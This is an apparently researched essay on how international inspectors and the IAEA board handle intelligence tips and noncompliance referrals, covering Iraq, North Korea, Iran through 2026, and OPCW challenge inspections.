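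The biological programme stayed hidden longer. UNSCOM, the commission that preceded UNMOVIC, had strong inspection rights from 1991 but needed four years to get an admission. In early 1995 it confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its civilian laboratories could use. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected that August, Iraq admitted producing large quantities of biological agents.

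American intelligence agencies had not done much better. In November 1990 they estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer. They had also thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, and Iraq later declared about 30,000. The WMD Commission thinks this helps explain the mistakes of 2002, because analysts who had underestimated Iraq once were determined not to do it again.

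Inspectors had good reason to want help from governments. Blix, who headed the IAEA in 1991, recalled that a government's information had guided several inspections that year, which uncovered important parts of the nuclear programme. The IAEA's board reported Iraq to the Council the same year. Governments, he said, had "eyes in the sky, ears in the ether" and access to defectors, which no international body could match. In March 2003 he told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors.

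He did not get it. The IAEA also repeatedly asked governments for information it could act on, and reported that what it received was limited, although this had improved towards the end. Governments may have been protecting their sources, and they may also have had little to give because there was not much in Iraq to find.

The two sides interpreted one discovery very differently. An accurate intelligence tip led inspectors to a scientist's home, where they found about 2,000 pages of genuine documents. Powell called this "dramatic confirmation" that Iraq was hiding material in private houses. The IAEA found that the documents dealt with Iraq's pre-1991 work on enriching uranium with lasers, so they were not evidence of a current programme.

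### How an agency can check a government's tip

Blix told the Council that inspectors must base their reports only on evidence that they can examine themselves and present publicly. Under this rule, an agency can use a secret tip to decide where to look, but it cannot offer the tip as proof. The government that supplied the tip can keep its source hidden, and the agency does not have to vouch for someone it has never met. The drawback is that an agency may have to stay silent about a real violation because it cannot reach the site. The IAEA applied a less strict standard of evidence in the North Korean case in 1993, when it showed its board American satellite images.

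The first safeguard is corroboration. Blix said that information was especially useful when it came from more than one source, but the mistaken claim about mobile laboratories had four. An agency needs to know whether its sources are independent, which is hard when it doesn't know who they are. It could still ask the supplying government whether that government's officers have questioned the source, and whether any of its agencies disagree. Honest answers would have exposed the weakness of the Curveball reports and the dispute over the tubes. Because governments may not answer honestly, a different type of evidence is better than another witness. In Iraq, an IAEA team that included customs investigators copied about 4,000 pages and 100 gigabytes of data from trading companies and purchasing departments to see what Iraq had been buying.

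An agency can also show the accusation to the accused state. This worked well with the tubes and the Niger papers, because Iraq's answers contained details that the IAEA could check. Powell's presentation gave Iraq no such opportunity. In a written response two weeks later, Iraq's ambassador complained that Powell had spoken for 90 minutes and Iraq had been given seven minutes to reply (Aldouri, 2003, *Annex to the letter dated 19 February 2003*). Disclosure can reveal a source, and it gives a guilty state time to move equipment or prepare a story. These risks are usually small for documents and past purchases, but if the tip concerns a particular building, inspectors should visit it before asking the state about it.

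Site visits can be valuable even when they find nothing prohibited. Some tips led UNMOVIC to sites that held only conventional munitions. Blix said inspectors learned from these visits that Iraq was moving conventional weapons around the country, which gave them a reason to doubt that trucks at a depot were a sign of chemical weapons. Visits are less useful for finding anything small enough to be driven away before inspectors arrive.

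An agency that takes its own samples avoids the doubts about origin that surrounded the yellow rain evidence. By mid-February UNMOVIC had collected more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples and had screened three-quarters of them in its own laboratory in Baghdad. The results matched Iraq's declarations. The IAEA tested water and sediment from Iraq's main rivers with methods sensitive enough to detect radioactive material from permitted medical use.

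Sampling works best on material that still exists. In early 2003 Iraq dug up bombs that it said it had filled with biological agents and destroyed in 1991. These and earlier excavations accounted for 128 of the 157 bombs, according to Arms Control Today, and liquid from two of them tested positive for anthrax. The tests supported Iraq's claim that it had destroyed the bombs, but could not establish how much anthrax it had made.

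## How the International Atomic Energy Agency refers states to the Council

The Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq their orders directly, but the IAEA normally works under safeguards agreements, in which a state declares its nuclear material to the agency and lets inspectors check it. Between 1991 and 2011, the agency's board reported six states to the Council for breaking these agreements, including North Korea more than once.

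### Article XII.C, step by step

The whole procedure takes up part of one paragraph in the IAEA Statute, Article XII.C:

1. Inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors.
3. The board calls on the state to remedy at once any noncompliance "which it finds to have occurred".
4. The board reports the noncompliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
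5. If the state does not put things right within a reasonable time, the board may cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials. The agency may also suspend the state's membership rights, which takes a two-thirds vote of its General Conference.

The first four steps are mandatory, since the Statute uses "shall" for each. The board's discretion comes from the words "which it finds to have occurred". It must report only noncompliance that it has found, and the Statute neither defines noncompliance nor sets a deadline for finding it.

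Officials use their judgment well before a case reaches the board. In *Proliferation Alert!*, Findlay (2015) writes that the head of the safeguards department sends the Director General a monthly list of irregularities, most of them minor and caused by problems like equipment breakdowns. If something looks more serious, inspectors ask the state to explain. The Director General may then call in its ambassador, write to a minister or visit the capital. If the state has a good explanation, its case may never come before the board.

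Article III.B.4 of the Statute provides a second way to reach the Council. The agency must notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence that comes up in the agency's work, even without a finding of noncompliance. When the board found Iran in noncompliance in 2005, it used the language of both articles.

### Reporting a state without proof of diversion

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, all parties except five recognised nuclear powers promise to accept IAEA safeguards and not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board may report a state to the Council if it concludes that inspectors cannot rule out the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, even without proof that diversion occurred. The board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Under paragraph 18, the board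 can also demand any action that is "essential and urgent" for verification. If the state refuses, the board is more likely to make a finding under paragraph 19.

The diplomats who negotiated this text around 1970 doubted that inspectors would ever catch a state with a bomb, so they wanted the board to be able to act on strong suspicion, according to Carlson (2022) in *IAEA safeguards*. Carlson thinks the board should ask whether diversion is more likely than not, the usual standard in international fact-finding, rather than treat every unexplained gap as diversion.

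Lawyers and officials disagree about the word "may" in paragraph 19. Findlay reads it as giving the board a choice about whether to report, which softens the "shall" in the Statute. Carlson cites a declassified American review of the negotiations and replies that "may" was included to permit reports based on suspicion. On his reading, the board must report any finding it makes. He has the better historical evidence, but his argument only covers what happens after a finding, and nothing in either document requires the board to make one.

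### A simple majority

Under Article VI.E of the IAEA Statute, the board decides noncompliance by a simple majority of members "present and voting". Only the size of the budget requires two thirds, unless the board decides to add other categories. Some commentary mistakenly gives the threshold for noncompliance as two thirds, possibly because the quorum is two thirds of the board.

Abstentions do not count as votes. In 2011 the board found Syria in noncompliance with 17 votes in favour, six against and 11 abstentions. The 17 votes came from half of the 34 governors present, so the resolution would have failed if abstentions had counted as votes. A governor who wants to avoid taking sides can therefore abstain without blocking the case. If a finding needed two thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, neither the 2011 finding on Syria nor the 2005 finding on Iran would have passed.

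### The record from 1991 to 2011

| State | Date of referral | Main evidence | Board decision (for–against–abstaining) | Council response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | Secret weapons-related work that inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War | 31–1–3 | Already enforcing its own disarmament order |
| Romania | June 1992 | 100 milligrams of plutonium from a secret 1985 experiment, which a new government disclosed | Chair's statement, no vote; for information only | None |
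| North Korea | April 1993 | Plutonium samples that contradicted its declaration; refusal of a special inspection | 28–2–4 | Resolution calling on it to comply |
| North Korea | February 2003 | Removal of inspectors and withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Resolution | No agreed action until a nuclear test in 2006, then sanctions |
| Libya | March 2004 | Its own admission of an enrichment programme and possession of weapon designs | Resolution; for information only | Statement welcoming its cooperation |
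| Iran | February 2006 | Years of undeclared enrichment and other nuclear work | 27–3–5 (finding in September 2005: 22–1–12) | Demand to suspend enrichment, then sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | June 2011 | A building, bombed in 2007, that was "very likely" a reactor | 17–6–11 | None |

The agency depended heavily on outside help to start these cases. Findlay notes that North Korea was the only major case it detected by itself. Inspectors learned the extent of Iraq's programme only after a war. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret sites, and Libya confessed after talks with Britain and the United States. The United States gave the agency its information on Syria seven months after Israel had bombed the building.

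Some states on the board also had their own interest in leniency. Iraq sat on the board in 1991 and cast the only vote against the finding on Iraq. Libya voted against the finding on North Korea in 1993 and later admitted to a secret nuclear programme. Syria voted against reporting Iran in February 2006, about a year and a half before Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria.

Findlay treats the falling majorities for the four contested findings, from 31 votes on Iraq to 17 on Syria, as a sign of politicization. The decline is less regular when votes to report states to the Council are included. Reporting Iran in 2006 received five more votes than the finding had four months earlier, and the vote to report Iran again in September 2026 was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions (Al-Monitor, 2026).

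### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and had 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but took more than six years. On 4 May 1992 it gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material, and inspectors arrived three weeks later.

The first clue came from the plutonium that North Korea had declared. States obtain plutonium, which can be used in bombs, by reprocessing used reactor fuel. The agency's analysis showed that the fuel had been in the reactor at a different time from the one North Korea gave, which suggested at least one earlier, undeclared round of reprocessing. According to Findlay, the initial gap between what North Korea reported and what inspectors found was only 60 grams, less than the 100 grams that the agency counts as a discrepancy. Safeguards staff argued about whether to tell Hans Blix, then the Director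 General. The inspector Olli Heinonen thought they should because he strongly suspected there was more, and they eventually did.

Blix gave North Korea several chances to correct its declaration. By late 1992 the agency suspected that two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex held undeclared waste, which could help show how much plutonium North Korea had extracted. Blix told his chief inspector at Yongbyon to insist that the North Koreans declare the sites. In December he asked for "visits", hoping to avoid a fight over a special inspection (the agency's term for access beyond its routine checks), but North Korea kept the inspectors out.

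In February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. North Korea refused that too, so he took the matter to the board. At a closed meeting on 22 February, governors saw American satellite pictures of a trench running from Yongbyon's radiochemistry laboratory to an underground waste tank. Nobody had shown the board American intelligence before. North Korea's ambassador also saw the pictures and called them fakes.

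The governors did not have to decide whether he was right. Brazil, China, India and Russia had been reluctant to demand an inspection, but that week the board unanimously adopted a resolution describing access to the two sites as "essential and urgent", the phrase from paragraph 18. The board did not accuse North Korea of noncompliance. If the tank was harmless, North Korea could prove it by letting inspectors in. Instead, it announced on 12 March that it was leaving the treaty.

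On 31 March Blix reported that North Korea was not complying with its safeguards agreement, which had taken effect less than a year earlier. The board agreed the next day, with only China and Libya voting against, and cited both Article XII.C and the corresponding article of the agreement.

The board used intelligence much more safely on North Korea than Colin Powell later did on Iraq. The suspicion first came from the agency's own samples, and the satellite pictures only showed inspectors where to look. Even if the pictures had been misleading, North Korea would still have refused an inspection its agreement allowed.

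The referral achieved little in the Council. The Council's resolution of 11 May 1993 "called upon" North Korea to comply but, because of Chinese opposition, did not demand it. In June 1994 North Korea removed large amounts of fuel from its Yongbyon reactor, which frustrated the agency's attempts to check its past activities. The board reported North Korea again and suspended most technical assistance to it. North Korea left the agency three days later. The United States then negotiated a freeze directly with North Korea. The Council did not impose sanctions until after North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006, 13 years after the first referral.

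The agency never requested a special inspection in Syria. Heinonen, by then head of safeguards, favoured one, but Director General Mohamed ElBaradei saw no obvious legal basis for it. Syria cleared the bombed site, let inspectors visit once, and then refused to let them return. In May 2011, based on satellite images, samples and the building's layout, the agency gave its "best assessment" that Syria had been constructing a reactor. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards, thought the board would have had a stronger case if Syria had first refused a special inspection. Russia argued that a destroyed building could not threaten international peace.

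### The delay over Iran

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group accused Iran of building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. By November 2003 ElBaradei had told the board that Iran had concealed many of its nuclear activities, in breach of its safeguards agreement. The board did not find Iran in noncompliance until 24 September 2005, and it reported Iran to the Council on 4 February 2006.

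The United States wanted an immediate finding of non-compliance and pressed ElBaradei to use that word in his reports, hoping to trigger a referral. Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate, and in October 2003 they persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and apply an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. That deal broke down in 2004. In a second deal, signed that November, Iran renewed the suspension on condition that the three governments would not support a referral.

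ElBaradei wrote "breach" instead, which his lawyers considered equivalent. He worried that Iran would leave the treaty as North Korea had, and the invasion of Iraq had made him wary of giving anyone grounds for military action. His sympathisers say he also wanted to allow more time for diplomacy.

By the time the board finally acted in 2005, Iran had elected a new president and resumed uranium conversion, a step towards enrichment, and the Europeans had lost patience. New evidence does not explain the timing, because ElBaradei's report that September contained nothing dramatic and the breaches it listed mostly dated from before October 2003. In the Arms Control Association article, Peter Jenkins, Britain's governor on the board at the time, calls the failure to make a finding in November 2003 "a conscious political decision" that almost all members were content with.

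The timing was therefore political, but not simply because allies were protecting Iran. Britain, France and Germany were not its allies, and they proposed the resolutions against it themselves once their deal had failed. Bloc loyalty probably mattered more in the 12 abstentions of September 2005. Jenkins suspects ElBaradei's private lobbying reduced the majority, but Findlay thinks solidarity among non-aligned states and Iran's own diplomacy had more influence.

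It is harder to say whether the delay was a mistake. During it, inspectors learned much through the additional protocol, and Iran suspended parts of its enrichment work. When the board reported Iran in February 2006, Iran immediately stopped applying the protocol. That is fairly good evidence that the threat of referral had been getting Iran to cooperate. But Iran's cooperation was inconsistent, and it often seemed to offer just enough to avoid being reported.

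An earlier referral might not have done better. In 2003 the Council was bitterly divided over Iraq. Between 2006 and 2010 it passed resolutions ordering Iran to suspend enrichment, stop building a heavy-water reactor and cooperate fully with inspectors. Iran did not comply with most of these demands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

### South Korea and Egypt

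In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a nuclear research institute had used lasers to make about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium in 2000 without declaring it. Inspectors then learned of undeclared uranium conversion in the 1980s and earlier experiments with plutonium separation and chemical enrichment. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

ElBaradei called the failures to report "a matter of serious concern". The board's chair repeated his words in a closing statement, adding that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. The board made no finding and sent nothing to the Council.

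This may not have been only carelessness. South Korea had refused to acknowledge the plutonium experiments in 1999, and in 2002 and 2003 it had turned down the agency's requests to visit the institute's laser centre. It also lobbied hard in Washington to avoid being grouped with North Korea and Iran. American officials were divided. John Bolton, a senior State Department official, suggested a referral, but some people suspected that he mainly wanted a precedent to use against Iran. The American ambassador eventually told the board that the violation was not worth reporting.

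Egypt's case reached the board in February 2005. Safeguards staff had noticed scientific publications that described nuclear work Egypt had never declared. The work, some of it 15 to 40 years old, included irradiating uranium and preparing to reprocess it. ElBaradei, an Egyptian, reported "repeated failures", and again the board made no finding. In 2007 and 2008 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at the same research site. Egypt blamed contaminated transport containers, and Heinonen wrote in 2010 that the question was still unresolved.

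The board did report Romania's secret experiment to the Council, though only for information. The experiment had involved 100 milligrams of plutonium, and Romania's new government had disclosed it voluntarily. The South Korean experiments also involved small amounts but had gone on for much longer. The most obvious difference is political, since Romania's new leaders were exposing a fallen dictator, while the governments of South Korea and Egypt would have been exposing themselves. ElBaradei later wrote that Romania's leaders had wanted to discredit the dictator further.

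The board had a respectable reason to be lenient, since it saw no evidence that South Korea was trying to build a bomb. Later inspections supported this judgment, and by 2007 the agency had concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use. But Romania's new government was not trying to build a bomb either. Even Jenkins, who defends the board's record, concedes that a finding and a report on South Korea would have helped the system.

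### Should reporting be automatic?

Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the safeguards department during both investigations, thinks the board was wrong about both countries. He considers South Korea's noncompliance clear. Findlay reports that he called the decision not to report it "an unfortunate precedent" that was at least partly politically motivated. If the board excuses a well-connected state, the next state can ask for the same treatment. Goldschmidt has also proposed that the Council adopt general resolutions that set out in advance what happens to any state the IAEA finds in noncompliance.

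There is a good case for automatic reports. A report is not a punishment, and the Council can ignore it, as it did with Syria. If the board routinely reported every serious breach, each report would carry less stigma, and governments would have less reason to fight over it. An international commission on nuclear disarmament argued in 2009 that the IAEA should apply technical criteria and leave politics to the Council.

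Jenkins replies in the Arms Control Association article that governments can use their discretion to make room for diplomacy or to give a state the benefit of the doubt. He also opposes a precise definition of noncompliance, because a majority of the board could refuse to report a dangerous violation that fell just outside it. He would rather have governors follow past cases, much as judges do. He admits that governors can disagree about what a past case established, because the board does not explain its decisions.

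The threat of a report can also be useful. When Egypt sent ElBaradei an angry letter about the uranium particles, he warned its ambassador that unless Egypt withdrew the letter, he would give the board a detailed account of Egypt's earlier failings. Egypt sent a conciliatory letter within days. ElBaradei could not have made that bargain if he had been required to report everything.

The bigger problem with automatic reporting is that governments would move their argument to an earlier step. The Statute already requires the board to report once it has made a finding, so governments have argued about whether to make the finding and, in 2003, about whether the Director General should write "non-compliance". If the Director General's report automatically triggered a referral to the Council, they would put more pressure on him. He also might not be stricter than the board. Jenkins thinks Iran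 would very likely have escaped a finding in 2005 if the decision had been ElBaradei's.

The reports on Romania and Libya suggest a more modest reform. The board could report all serious breaches to the Council and mark those that need no action as "for information". The board used this label for Libya partly to show other states, including Iran, that admitting breaches would count in their favour. The label does not bind the Council, which could still decide that a case was a threat to peace. South Korea would no doubt have objected to any report, but it could have used the label to distinguish its case clearly from North Korea's.

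## Iran in 2025 and 2026: a referral to a divided Council

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the second time, 20 years after the first. The noncompliance finding behind the referral was 15 months old and stemmed from uranium traces from a programme that ended in the early 2000s. Between the finding and the referral, Israel and the United States went to war with Iran twice, and inspectors lost access to its most important nuclear sites.

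### Uranium at four undeclared sites

Since 2019 inspectors had been investigating four places that Iran had never declared to the agency: Lavisan-Shian, Marivan, Varamin and Turquzabad. They had found man-made uranium particles at several of these sites, and Iran's explanations did not convince them. In November 2024 the board asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a full assessment. He delivered it on 31 May 2025 in the IAEA's report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025).

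The agency connected the four sites for the first time, according to an analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American research group. The agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme". It also concluded that Iran had kept leftover nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, then moved it somewhere the agency could not trace. Some uranium from laboratory experiments in the late 1990s was also unaccounted for.

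Iran answered on 3 June, in its Permanent Mission's *Note explicative* (2025), that the lack of evidence of military diversion confirmed that its programme was peaceful. The agency had not shown diversion, but it had said that it could not tell whether the undeclared material had been used up, mixed with declared material or hidden. It therefore could not confirm that the material had been used peacefully.

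### The finding of 12 June 2025

The board found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), contains three separate findings:

1. Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material were noncompliance under Article XII.C of the Statute.
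2. The agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons, which is the test in paragraph 19 of the safeguards agreement.
3. Grossi's inability to confirm that the programme was peaceful raised questions within the Security Council's competence.

Any of these would have allowed the board to report Iran to the Council, but it put that off, saying only that it would address the "timing and content" of a report later. The breach it found was Iran's failure to answer questions, and it did not accuse Iran of building a bomb.

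Iran's government said that none of the agency's reports had cited noncompliance, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak (*Iran's FM, AEOI issue joint statement to react to IAEA anti-Iran resolution*, 2025). Even if that is right, the Statute leaves the finding of noncompliance to the board, and Mohamed ElBaradei had also avoided the word in 2003.

The IAEA board made the finding in June 2025, the day before the bombing began. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) mistakenly dates it to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into bombed sites. The board's resolution of 10 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), only recalled the earlier finding.

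### The strikes and the loss of access

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined the attack. The Jerusalem Post reports that Iranian officials have accused the agency of providing a justification. The noncompliance vote the day before probably did not cause the attack, since an air campaign of that size takes more than a day to prepare. Still, the sequence gave Iran and other states reason to fear that a noncompliance finding could be followed by military action as well as legal consequences. On 25 June Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency.

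Inspectors regained some access. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on steps towards resuming inspections, and in November Grossi told the board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA (2025)). At the same meeting, the board demanded that Iran account for its enriched uranium and the bombed sites. Iran responded by formally cancelling the Cairo agreement (Davenport (2025)). A second war began on 28 February 2026.

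By the agency's last figure, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. Grossi has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month but have not been able to verify it since June 2025. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that they also do not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had told them about the plant in June 2025, and they were due to visit it on the day the bombing started.

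### What the board sent to New York

On 1 September 2026 Grossi reported Iran's "continued refusal to engage the Agency". He said the agency could not verify the status of the facilities it had been kept out of, or of the nuclear material in them. Eight days later the board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and one member did not vote because it was behind on its dues, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

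The board asked Grossi to report the new resolution and earlier ones to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The file for the two UN bodies contains the new resolution, two earlier resolutions and Grossi's latest report, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The board also again called on Iran to remedy its noncompliance "urgently" and backed a diplomatic settlement.

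The file therefore combined two disputes. The finding of noncompliance concerned old uranium traces, but Grossi's latest report concerned declared sites that inspectors could no longer enter. In June 2026 the board had linked the two by treating the denial of access as part of Iran's failure to remedy the original breach, so it did not have to make a new finding against a country under attack. Linking them also allowed Iran to argue mainly about access, where it had the better excuse, and to say little about the traces.

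### The arguments for and against reporting

The United States, Britain, France and Germany sponsored the resolution. Speaking for all four, the American ambassador said it was needed "to send the message that safeguards obligations are not optional". In a joint statement published by the UK government (2026), the sponsors added that the Statute obliges the board to report any noncompliance it finds, and that the board had repeatedly put off reporting to give Iran time. The wording of the Statute supports them, but their own conduct was less consistent with it, because for 15 months they had treated a mandatory report as something they could withhold as leverage.

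Iran, Russia and China replied in a joint statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicizing "what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". The legal objection looks weak, because a valid majority had found Iran in noncompliance and the report followed from that finding.

The charge of politicization has more support. One of the four sponsors was at war with Iran, and American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in the week of the vote. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". However, the finding predates both wars, and Iran has not treated access purely as a matter of safety. Two weeks after the vote, its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which sounds more like a bargaining position than a safety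 concern.

Iran could also have told the agency in writing how much uranium it had and where it was, without letting inspectors in. The board had asked for this information in June. In November Iran told the agency it was worried that information about its programme might be "disclosed, misused or exploited", and complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for such information. A government that expects more air strikes has a reason to hide its uranium whether or not it wants a bomb. Inspectors outside the country have little chance of telling whether it is hiding the uranium to protect it from strikes or to build a bomb.

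### Is Iran still on the Council's agenda?

When the Council received the referral, its members could not agree on whether it was still dealing with Iran. In 2015 Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. Under the resolution's "snapback" mechanism, if a party to the deal reported that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to continue the relief. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because a permanent member could block continued relief but not the return of sanctions.

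Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback mechanism in August 2025. A Russian and Chinese attempt to delay it failed on 26 September, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. The UN Secretariat considers the sanctions back in force since 27 September. Russia and China say that the three governments never validly triggered snapback, that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, and that the Council has finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue.

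In practice, Council members fought over the committee that is supposed to oversee the sanctions. In June 2026 Russia called a procedural vote to try to stop a Council meeting about it, and lost by 11 votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*). The day after the IAEA board's vote in September, Arab News reported that Russia and China had again rejected the committee's legitimacy, "effectively blocking its work" (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*).

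### The veto of 17 September

On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution to extend the mandate of a panel of experts that was meant to monitor the sanctions. The draft received 11 votes in favour and two against, with Pakistan and Somalia again abstaining. It would have passed without the vetoes, whereas Russia's 2022 draft on Ukrainian laboratories had too few votes in favour.

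The vetoed draft dealt only with the panel. The vetoes left the sanctions in place and did not affect the referral, since the board can report a state without anyone's permission. They also did not interrupt any monitoring, because the experts the UN Secretary-General had proposed for the panel a year earlier were never approved, according to Newsday's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

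Russia argued that without a valid snapback, a panel had no legal basis. The American delegate, Jennifer Locetta, said that Russia and China wanted to suppress reporting on their own dealings with Iran. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that she said her government would now concentrate on getting a chair for the sanctions committee. Western governments could also set up their own monitoring team, as they did after a Russian veto ended the UN panel on North Korea in 2024. That would keep information coming, but the states making the accusations would again be collecting the evidence.

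The General Assembly must now hold a debate within ten working days of a veto. At the debate on this veto, on 1 October, China blamed the deadlock on the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

The Council met to discuss the referral on 27 October. Grossi asked Iran to grant immediate access, which he said was its legal obligation. Russia rejected the meeting's legality, and Iran accused the Council's Western members of a double standard for keeping silent about the attacks on its territory, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran censures UN Security Council double standard on nuclear inspections* (2026). The news agency AFP described the referral as largely symbolic, given the two vetoes (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear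 watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

In November Iran told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities. On 7 December the Council heard another briefing, on the Secretary-General's latest report about Resolution 2231. China had said he should stop submitting these reports. The Council has apparently taken no decision in response to the referral.

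### What the findings changed

On the IAEA's board, support for action against Iran grew:

| Date | What the board decided | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Iran is in noncompliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Iran must account for its uranium and bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Iran has failed to remedy its noncompliance | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Report Iran to the Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

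The board's membership changes each September, so the same 35 governments were on it for the last three votes. A net four of them moved from abstaining to voting in favour, even though each vote was on a more serious step. The agency's conclusions about the old sites had not changed in those ten months, but inspectors had been shut out for longer, which is probably part of the reason for the shift. Iran's missile attacks on its Gulf neighbours may also have lost it sympathy.

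The referral does not seem to have changed any votes in the Security Council. The Council split on 17 September the same way it had in the procedural vote in June, including the two abstentions. This is only a rough test, because the two votes were on different questions and both were really about snapback. In 2006, by contrast, Russia and China had let the Council impose sanctions on Iran after a finding that also rested on undeclared nuclear work. The agency's evidence was hardly weaker in 2025, but relations among the permanent members were much worse, which explains the difference better than anything in the inspectors' reports.

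The central facts also remain in dispute. The agency and American intelligence have long believed that Iran had a coordinated nuclear weapons programme until 2003, but Iran denies that it ever sought such weapons. Nobody outside Iran can say for certain what happened to the material from Turquzabad.

Losing access has made the agency's evidence less specific. In May 2025 it could name sites, dates and types of material. Without inspectors on the ground, it has had to rely on satellite images. Grossi said in October 2025 that these had shown movement near the enriched uranium, but that the movement did not imply enrichment. By September 2026 the agency was mainly reporting that it did not know the status of the uranium that matters most. Paragraph 19 lets the board report a state on that basis, but its drafters do not seem to have planned for a state that could blame the agency's lack of knowledge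 on bombing by its accusers.

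## Chemical weapons and nuclear tests: agencies that wait for a state to ask

As head of the IAEA, Hans Blix could request a special inspection himself when he suspected North Korea in 1993. The head of the OPCW has no such power. Its inspectors routinely visit the facilities that states have declared, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention they can search an undeclared site only if a member state names it and asks. The treaty banning nuclear tests has a similar rule. In both cases, governments created an agency with its own experts and equipment but kept for themselves the decision to accuse another state.

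### How a challenge inspection works

The convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. Any of them may request a challenge inspection of any place under another party's control, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The treaty's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and an annex set out the procedure:

1. The accusing state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It must identify the site, the point of entry (usually an international airport), the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion.
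2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete. He does not judge whether the suspicion is sound.
3. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. This takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, and they must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.
4. The accused state receives the request at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
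5. If the accused state rejects the requested perimeter around the site, it has 24 hours after the landing to propose another. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the alternative perimeter, the alternative becomes final.
6. The inspectors report what they found and how well the state cooperated. The Council then considers whether a breach occurred, and also whether the accuser abused its right to ask.

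The inspection perimeter is likely to cause the most trouble. Greengarden (2020) explains in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that an accused state could propose a smaller perimeter that leaves out an incriminating building, or a larger one that gives it more places to hide things. The state may also remove sensitive papers and equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

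Under these time limits, a guilty state could have about four and a half days between the first warning and a final perimeter. That is long enough to drive away a stock of gas cylinders, but probably not to clean up a factory that made nerve agent. Some chemicals leave lasting traces. Greengarden cites a forensic team that found sarin and mustard gas in an Iraqi Kurdish village more than four years after Iraqi aircraft bombed it. Chlorine, however, disperses quickly and leaves very little behind.

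### Nearly thirty years without a request

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and none appears to have done so by late 2026. No state had requested an investigation of alleged use either. This is the convention's other special procedure, which examines places where someone may have used chemical weapons.

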